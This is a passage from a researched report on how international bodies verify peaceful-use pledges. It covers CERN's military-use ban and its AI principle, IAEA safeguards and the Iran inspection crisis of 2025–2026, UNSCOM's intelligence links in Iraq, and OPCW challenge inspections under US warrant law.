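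CERN normally expects civilian groups at a partner institute to be clearly separate from military ones. The shared computing project and the tests at Raduga suggest that the separation in Dubna is weak. CERN has responded only with a general statement that all its collaborations are peaceful.

Defenders of the exception value it because they expect that widening an open channel after the war will be easier than rebuilding a closed one. Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist, says keeping the contact open is positive. Alexander Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and works in Hamburg, fears that young physicists with no way into CERN will turn to China or to Russian military work.

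Ukraine put the institute under sanctions in August 2025, and Hryn'ova has urged the European Union and the G7 to do the same. When Physics World asked the institute about her findings, its spokesman said nobody from the administration could comment.

### Civil clauses at universities

Many universities and national laboratories have made promises similar to CERN's. In Germany these are called civil clauses, voluntary commitments to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. Altmann and colleagues trace them to the Technical University of Berlin, which opened in 1946 after German science had served the Nazi war effort. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, pledged in 1950 never to take part in research for war and repeated the pledge in 1967.

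Governments now want more cooperation between civilian and military researchers. In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time. The Science Council responded in 2017 by reaffirming its pledge. It objected that the programme let the government intervene in research, and asked for more civilian funding. In March 2024 the German research ministry called for financial incentives to encourage civilian and military institutions to work together, and an expert commission proposed ending the separation between them. The association of German university heads objected that civilian research money could be diverted to defence.

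In June 2024 the directors of DESY, an accelerator centre that had already sanctioned Russian institutes over the war, asked whether it should still limit itself to peaceful research. Opponents started a petition. Sanctioning Russian institutes and ending the limit are compatible if the aim is to help Ukraine and its allies, but harder to reconcile if it is to keep science away from war, as Altmann and colleagues advocate.

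Advocates of dual-use research argue that Europe faces too serious a military threat to keep publicly funded science separate from its defence. Altmann and colleagues answer that military funding brings secrecy and political control, and that only purely civilian projects can guarantee results open to the whole world. CERN's experience supports them on openness but less on political independence, since governments ended the collaboration with Russia while the ban on military work was fully in force.

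Civil clauses are also much easier to remove than CERN's rule. A university can usually repeal its own declaration, and a parliament can override it, as Bavaria's did. All 25 member states would have to agree to remove Article II.

### CERN's rules for AI

CERN has extended its ban on military work to artificial intelligence. Its ninth AI principle reads: "Any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only." The principle binds the organization, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities. It covers both the software CERN buys and the systems its scientists develop, whether they are used for physics or office work.

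The principles provide a partial basis for checking that work is non-military, since they require users to document when and how they use AI and a human to assess the results. CERN could also ask each project to declare its purpose and source of money, and compare the declaration with what runs on its computers. But an auditor would often struggle to tell what the code was for, because CERN develops AI to find rare signals in enormous amounts of data, and armed forces do something similar when they search sensor recordings. Inspecting people's files more closely could also conflict with the principle on privacy.

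CERN's partners process much of the LHC data on a worldwide grid of computing centres, in which the Dubna institute takes part. CERN can refuse a user access to the grid, but it does not run the partners' machines and would need their cooperation to audit them.

Publication helps to enforce the ban in physics but is less useful for AI. An army cannot use a published measurement of the Higgs boson, but anyone can copy and run published AI software. In its AI strategy for 2026–2030, CERN favours open-source release and promises to pass AI methods on to industry and start-ups. The ninth principle covers the use of AI at CERN, so it does not apply to an army that downloads the software. A licence could forbid military use, but the software would then no longer be open source in the usual sense, and CERN would be unlikely to learn of a violation.

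Contracts are easier to check because CERN knows which company is receiving a method. It can require civilian use, as it already does in its agreements with non-member countries, and could ask the company to report any defence customers. Anyone planning a "CERN for AI" would face the same choice between open release and control over later use.

Someone at CERN would also need the authority to investigate. The strategy leaves departments and experiments responsible for AI projects, under a model it calls "freedom in a framework". The chief information officer coordinates, and two committees discuss priorities and risks. The strategy does not repeat the ban on military use or assign anyone to enforce it.

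## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the pledge of peaceful use

CERN requires its partners to use its results for peaceful purposes but has no inspectors to check that they do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants, where they measure the material and compare the result with the operator's records. According to the IAEA, they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Since June 2025, however, war and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors have kept them away from enough uranium for about ten bombs.

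### Two different pledges

Governments approved the Agency's Statute in October 1956. Article II requires the Agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that no one uses its assistance "in such a way as to further any military purpose". Under Article XI, a government that wants the Agency's help with a project, such as fuel for a research reactor, must promise not to use that help for any military purpose and must accept inspection of the project.

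The phrase "any military purpose" is broad enough to cover a submarine engine as well as a bomb. But the clause applies only to what the Agency supplies or supervises, and the Agency never became a large supplier. The clause does not cover an enrichment plant that a country builds with its own engineers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers more material but forbids fewer uses. A state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it came from, but it gives up only nuclear explosives and may still use uranium for other military purposes. Most of the Agency's inspections now check compliance with this narrower promise.

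### From a declaration to the Security Council

Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency, and the agreement nearly always follows a model text from 1971. The procedure has six steps.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and hands over the design of every plant that will hold any. Under a rule known as modified Code 3.1 it must do this as soon as it decides to build. The older rule allowed it to wait until 180 days before the first material arrived.

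2. The operator keeps accounts of the material. The state reports what comes in and goes out, and the operator regularly takes a physical inventory. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, should come to zero. It rarely does exactly, because uranium sticks to pipes and scales are imperfect, so the Agency tests whether measurement error can explain the difference.

3. Inspectors install seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, which saves measuring the contents again. The Agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to restore after a gap. Iran removed monitoring equipment that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the Agency lost track of its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, as IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records.

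4. Inspectors visit. They count and weigh containers, take samples and wipe surfaces for stray particles. States that accept an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, also let them into places the state has not declared. Inspectors used this right in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, Grossi told the Board in a statement published by the IAEA. Rafael Grossi is the Agency's Director General.

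5. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. He does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. Under Iran's agreement, the Board can act if it finds that the Agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing.

6. If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to put matters right and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Agency can withdraw its own help and suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

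The Agency's inspectors cannot force their way into a plant. If a government keeps them out, the Agency can only report the refusal, and any further response is political.

### Iran's uranium in significant quantities

To judge how much missing material would matter, the Agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

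IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The conversion takes two steps:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

The answer is slightly too high if some of the material was below 60 per cent. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran would first have to enrich the uranium to around 90 per cent and then build the weapon. The 60 per cent material made up less than a twentieth of Iran's enriched uranium by weight, so the total tonnage is a poor measure of the danger.

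The Agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month because it can be made into a weapon so quickly. The IAEA reported at the time of the first Israeli strikes that inspectors had last checked Iran's stock a few days before them. Plans for an "IAEA for AI" would need some comparable quantity that inspectors could count.

### Weapons and submarines outside the pledge

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They have offered the Agency some civilian plants for inspection, but their weapons programmes are outside safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. In Israel, the Agency monitors the Soreq research centre but has no access to the reactor at Dimona, as The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer'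 to Israeli nuclear research site* notes. Iran, Israel and the United States have fought over Iran's nuclear programme since 2025, and of the three, only Iran had promised to put all its nuclear material under inspection.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement also gives states without nuclear weapons an exception. They can withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material and must tell the Agency its quantity and composition. The state and the Agency then agree on when safeguards stop and resume. The Agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets. While the exception lasts, inspectors cannot confirm by ordinary means that the material is in a reactor.

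No state had used the exception when Australia announced in September 2021 that Britain and the United States would help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under a plan published in March 2023, Australia would buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a British design. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. One reactor probably holds several hundred kilograms, comparable to Iran's whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

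China objects that handing tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons defeats the purpose of the treaty. It wants all the Agency's members to decide how the exception applies. Australia answers that the treaty permits naval reactors and that the arrangement is for Australia and the Agency to negotiate before it goes to the Board. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and would receive the reactors as sealed units with the fuel already inside.

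Australia has the better case on the text, since paragraph 14 exists for this kind of use and does not exclude imported fuel. China also has an obvious military reason to oppose the submarines. But the precedent is a problem even if Australia never misuses any of the fuel. In 2018 Iran told the Agency that it intended to build naval reactors one day. A country with its own enrichment plants could ask for the same exception and withdraw uranium from safeguards, and that uranium would be much easier to divert than fuel welded into an Australian submarine.

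### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed for years to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. That day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

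Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, and the president signed the law a week later. UN News (2025) reported Grossi's reply that a domestic decision did not change Iran's treaty obligations. On 9 September, he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones.

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 19 November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). They had not entered any of the seven bombed plants that had held nuclear material, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium stock, and Iran declared the agreement terminated. Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation,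 according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. However, the Agency had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

By February 2026 the Agency was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the inspectors stopped work for a second time. They returned on 1 June to inspect the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

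Later in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, set a new condition that the Agency must first approve a protocol for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

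On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. Twenty-three states voted for the resolution, China, Russia and Niger voted against it, and eight abstained, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). After the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China oppose the referral and hold vetoes, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

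Inspectors visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September. Murphy (2026), reporting from the Board's November meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, writes that these were the only inspections of the quarter. The Agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. On 7 December, Eslami said that there were no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

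### Can war suspend inspection?

Iran says it has not broken its obligations but cannot carry them out. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover events that make performance impossible and a fundamental change of circumstances. He points out that the Agency itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons and has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

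The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply in a joint statement that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They accept that safety concerns have affected the inspectors' work, but note that the Agency has said repeatedly that no technical or safety reason now prevents it from visiting the bombed plants.

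Najafi's argument is strongest for a bombed plant during a war, when another strike could come at any time. It explains less about the undamaged sites, many of which inspectors visited in autumn 2025. Iran also admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, even though it had reported attacks there in March and April. Danger to inspectors also doesn't explain why Iran has not sent the written report on its uranium that the agreement requires, since they can receive it without visiting a plant.

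Iran may instead be withholding the report because it fears another attack. An accurate report would state where the uranium is, and the US president has publicly threatened more strikes on nuclear facilities. In February Iran told the Agency that normal safeguards would conflict with its "essential security considerations". A government that expects an enemy to use its declarations to choose targets has a strong reason to stop making them, whether or not it wants a bomb.

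The claim about the missing gram is true but proves little now. Before the strikes, the Agency could account for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to within a few kilograms. Now it cannot say how large the stock is or where it is. The strikes wrecked much of the enrichment programme and also ended the best outside knowledge of what it had produced.

### The charge that secrets reached Israel

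Iran also accuses the Agency of passing information to its enemies. In June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars, citing an intelligence source, said captured Israeli documents showed that the Agency had secretly given Israel confidential letters from Tehran and had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried the report. Eslami repeated the general charge against Grossi in November 2026, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

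The published documents give the accusation little support. Iran International, a Persian-language opposition channel, reports that they include emails in Hebrew and what appears to be a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the Agency asks Grossi for a meeting. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and ambassadors meet routinely. Other emails discuss academic panels. *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025), in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom, found no concrete evidence in the first batch. Israel Hayom is not a neutral source, but nothing in these descriptions shows the Agency handing over a secret.

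Iran's intelligence minister said the files held photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and that Israel had spied on the Agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. This fits poorly with the first claim, because if it is true, Israel could have obtained Iranian secrets without Grossi's help. The suspicion is not absurd, since governments had used UN inspections in Iraq for spying in the 1990s.

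On 9 June 2025, a day before the Fars report, Grossi accused Iran of secretly obtaining and analysing confidential Agency documents some years earlier. The Agency had "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The Agency has not published that evidence either, and his accusation does not answer the charge about the letters and the scientists' names.

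Leaks to the press are easier to establish. Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) reports a complaint by Iran's foreign ministry that Agency reports regularly reach Western media before their release. Reuters and the Associated Press described the confidential report of 13 November 2026 on the day the Agency sent it to member states. Any government that received the report could have passed it on, so the coverage does not identify the source.

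Some sensitive details come out through official channels. The Agency's June 2026 report, which the Board made public within a week, names the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and describes the traffic at their entrance. Other governments need such facts to judge whether Iran is complying, but military planners can also use them.

### Protecting secrets and inspectors

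The Statute forbids Agency staff to take instructions from governments or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information. Under the model agreement, the Agency may ask an inspected state only for the information it needs. It may share details only with the Board and with staff who require them, and may publish a summary only if the state agrees. The state can also keep its most sensitive designs on its own premises and let inspectors read them there.

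States can also refuse individual inspectors, whom the Agency proposes by name. This helps keep out suspected spies, but it also lets a government remove inspectors who know its plants too well. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The Agency protested but could not send them back.

These rules all restrain the Agency's staff, so they offer less protection once information reaches the Board, whose members include governments with intelligence services and a government at war with Iran. Iran raised the issue again in November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. It asked the Agency to make sure that nobody would misuse what Iran had declared.

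The Agency protects inspectors mainly by withdrawing them, as it did in June 2025. Its members have also passed resolutions, the first in the 1980s, stating that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and the Agency's Statute. Director General Rafael Grossi cited these resolutions on the day the Israeli strikes on Iran began. The resolutions carry no penalty, and the Agency cannot defend a plant or the people inside it.

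Iran's request for a wartime protocol is reasonable in principle, because inspectors entering a bombed enrichment plant would face toxic uranium compounds, unstable tunnels and perhaps unexploded weapons. But the Cairo agreement, which Iran ended, had already set procedures for visits after an attack.

### The Board and the budget

Countries with advanced nuclear industries have a lasting advantage on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing Board reserves about 13 of the 35 seats for the members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore sit on the Board permanently in practice, while most members rotate on and off.

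The Board decides most matters by majority vote, so Iran had no veto, unlike the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, which decide by consensus. The United States, which was bombing Iran, helped draft the resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council and could vote on that resolution. Najafi called this a weaponisation of the Agency. However, majority voting also lets the Board act against a state with powerful friends, and the finding rested on reports by the Agency's staff, who began complaining about the undeclared sites years before the war.

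Large contributors also have influence through their funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the Agency's regular budget and has used this as leverage. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under Agency safeguards, and the following year the Agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States withheld its contribution. The United States returned in 1983, after the Agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

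A member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote, which can leave small contributors with no influence. In September 2026, one member of the Board could not vote on Iran because it was in arrears.

The Agency's regular budget does not cover all its work, so some inspections depend on voluntary payments from governments. In August 2025 the IAEA put the cost of monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, together with the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of that, and donors had promised enough to last until the end of January 2026.

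## Weapons inspectors, spying and the right to refuse a search

Iran accuses the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Israel but has offered little proof. A similar accusation against the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, proved at least partly true. UNSCOM was a civilian body with the right to enter military sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in 1997, has similar rights. Both bodies had to convince armies and companies that their inspectors would look only for banned weapons.

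### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, according to its successor's staffing plan, published by Security Council Report. Borrowing staff was quick and cost the UN little, and few people outside government knew how to recognise a nerve agent plant.

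UNSCOM also got help from national intelligence agencies, because Iraqi security units were hiding weapons and documents from the inspectors. The inspectors began listening to the units' conversations to find out where. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led many of the inspections, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners for the units' radio and phone frequencies. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

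By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM, thought carrying the equipment had become too dangerous. In March 1998 a CIA officer set up an automatic listening device in Baghdad, according to a New York Times account that Vest and Madsen (1999) summarise. They write that the United States took control of UNSCOM's intelligence work around this time.

The units under surveillance belonged to President Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. A recording that helped an inspector find a hidden document could therefore also help a foreign government bomb or overthrow him.

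### The reports of 1999

In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and American and British forces bombed the country for four days. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return, as IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) records.

Three weeks later the Washington Post published the first of several reports on spying. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government, his confidants told Gellman (1999), in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*. Annan reportedly told his own staff that he knew of no such activities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*

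*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials soon admitted the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but said it was only a by-product of the search for weapons. They denied any joint plan to bring down Saddam Hussein. Butler also denied that his inspectors were spies, telling the Boston Globe "Absolutely not," as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

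On 2 March the Post described a separate operation. For three years American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and UNSCOM had neither known of this nor benefited from it, according to Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment they installed, to intercept microwave transmissions between commanders and their units, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did had been to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

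Most of this came from unnamed officials, and the newspapers disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. The admitted facts are still serious, because information that inspectors gathered inside Iraq reached a government that was bombing the country. UNSCOM seems to have been a victim of the operation reported in March, but the Iraqi government could hardly have been expected to tell a victim from a participant, since the antennas had come in with a UN team.

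UNSCOM's inspections had already stopped, and Iraq had refused to readmit it, before the first report of spying appeared. The revelations mainly made it harder to argue for UNSCOM's return, although Vest and Madsen concluded that they ended it.

### New rules for UNSCOM's successor

The Security Council asked Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to lead a panel on what should come next. Amorim sent the Council the panel's report in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999). Under the report, governments could still give intelligence to the inspectors, but the relationship "should be one-way only" (quoted by the Acronym Institute). On 17 December the Council voted 11 to none to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New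 Monitoring Commission for Iraq*, 1999).

UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* states that its inspectors were UN employees, paid with money from Iraqi oil exports. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Former UNSCOM inspectors could apply for the jobs, but they had to compete with outsiders and give their full allegiance to the UN, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge, continued to accept American satellite pictures. But he said in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections* that he wanted no other intelligence until he had hired his own expert to judge it.

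These rules gave governments less reason to share what they knew, since they would get nothing back. Paying inspectors a UN salary meant that governments no longer openly employed them, but it could not stop an inspector from secretly reporting to a government.

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the American teams that searched the country afterwards. Inspectors working under the stricter rules came closer to the truth than intelligence agencies with many more secret sources. But Iraq had little left to hide by then, so UNMOVIC never had to overcome the kind of concealment that had led UNSCOM to start eavesdropping.

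### How chemical inspections work

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, with no exempt group like the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Each member declares its weapons, its former weapons plants and the civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers use to make plastics.

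In a routine inspection, inspectors check a declared site against its declaration. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 plants at random, but weights the selection by what it knows about each plant and to spread inspections evenly between countries. An inspection therefore does not imply suspicion of the plant.

A challenge inspection starts from an accusation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the article in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the detailed timetable in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

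1. The accusing state names the site, the rule it suspects someone of breaking and its grounds for suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 members sit, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither of the two states concerned may take part in the decision.

2. The Director-General warns the accused state at least 12 hours before the team lands. Nobody on the team may be a national of either state. The accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees.

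3. The team and the accused state settle the boundary of the site. The state may propose a wider boundary than the accuser asked for, and its version stands if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site.

4. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime. They log and photograph vehicles that leave, and can take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may check lorries, within limits, but may not search people or private cars.

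5. The state must let the team inside the area that the accuser named no later than 108 hours after the team landed.

6. The team's report goes to every member and covers how far the state cooperated as well as what the inspectors found. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right.

The 108 hours consist of up to 36 hours to reach the site and 72 hours to argue about the boundary. With the minimum notice added, the accused state can have five days between the warning and the search:

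12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

Someone could carry a vial or a notebook out of the building in that time. A production line would be much harder to move past the inspectors at the gate, and dismantling it could leave traces that sampling would detect.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, and a week later an American-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. A request made the day after the attack could in theory have put inspectors inside before the bombing, but they would have had to work in a war zone, under a government with a long record of obstructing them.

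### Managed access and confidentiality

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the host negotiate access room by room. Under this arrangement, called managed access, agreed limits protect secrets and legal rights at the site. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a random selection of buildings to enter or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site.

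The host must then make every reasonable effort to prove another way that it is hiding nothing relevant. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Limiting what inspectors can see works fairly well for chemistry because they only need to answer a narrow question. An instrument can show whether a sample contains a nerve agent without revealing the rest of a company's recipe. Logging off the computers doesn't hinder a chemical inspector much, but it would leave an inspector at an AI data centre with almost nothing to examine.

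Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated information they happen to learn. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years beyond their employment. Some plans and photographs stay locked up at the plant. If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and in serious cases may lift the offender's immunity from prosecution.

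OPCW staff may not share what they learn about a member with a state, a person or another organisation. This rule would have forbidden UNSCOM's arrangement with the United States. But the OPCW routinely sends members each other's declarations, and it accepts no liability if its staff leak a company's secrets. The US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) gives American companies some recourse by letting them sue their own government if an inspector's actions deprive them of property.

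### American warrants and the president's refusal

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and a search without the owner's consent usually requires a judge's warrant. Paragraph 41 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections requires a state to give inspectors "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches, but a state may not use the paragraph to hide a violation.

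Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the American government must first ask for the owner's consent to an inspection, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then go to a judge, normally without the owner present. The proof required depends on the kind of inspection.

The government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, which doesn't require any suspicion of the owner. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government swears that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures in choosing it, and that the visit stays within limits, such as the cap of one routine inspection a year that applies to most plants.

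For a challenge inspection, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. It must also show the judge the accusing state's evidence. A foreign government that relied on a secret informant might have to reveal enough about that person to convince an American court before the 108-hour deadline. Once a warrant is issued, an owner who wilfully refuses entry breaks the law.

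Two further provisions protect the country more than the owner. Inspectors may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States, although the treaty lets the OPCW use approved laboratories in other countries. The president may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The treaty lets a state protect its security through managed access, but the state must still let the inspectors in. If other governments claimed the president's power to refuse, any of them could block the inspection of a secret weapons plant.

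### Whether legal rights weaken inspection

The American rules could weaken a challenge inspection. The treaty requires the accusing country to state its concern and the information behind it, but an American judge requires probable cause, so a judge could refuse a search that the OPCW's Council had let go ahead. The United States would then have to give the inspectors some other proof of compliance. The rules have little effect on routine inspections beyond the delay of getting a warrant. The president's power to refuse an inspection could do the most damage, but it doesn't protect individual rights, since a factory owner who objects to a search cannot invoke it.

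The OPCW's worst failure was in Syria and did not involve warrants. Syria joined in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 sites. The organisation believes there were about 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council described "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Bashar al-Assad's government. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The inspectors' treaty rights stayed the same, but the new government opened undeclared sites. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets.

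This evidence is incomplete because nobody has ever tried a challenge inspection against an unwilling American owner. Legal protections can also make inspection easier to accept. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, but would probably have fought it if inspectors had been free to copy its formulas.

### Votes, hackers and a lost seat

Members have fought over control of the OPCW since its early years. In 2002 the United States accused the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement and sought to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. On 22 April members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded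 him compensation.

At that time the OPCW could report that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The team blamed Syrian forces for four attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the armed group Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017, as The Trench recounts.

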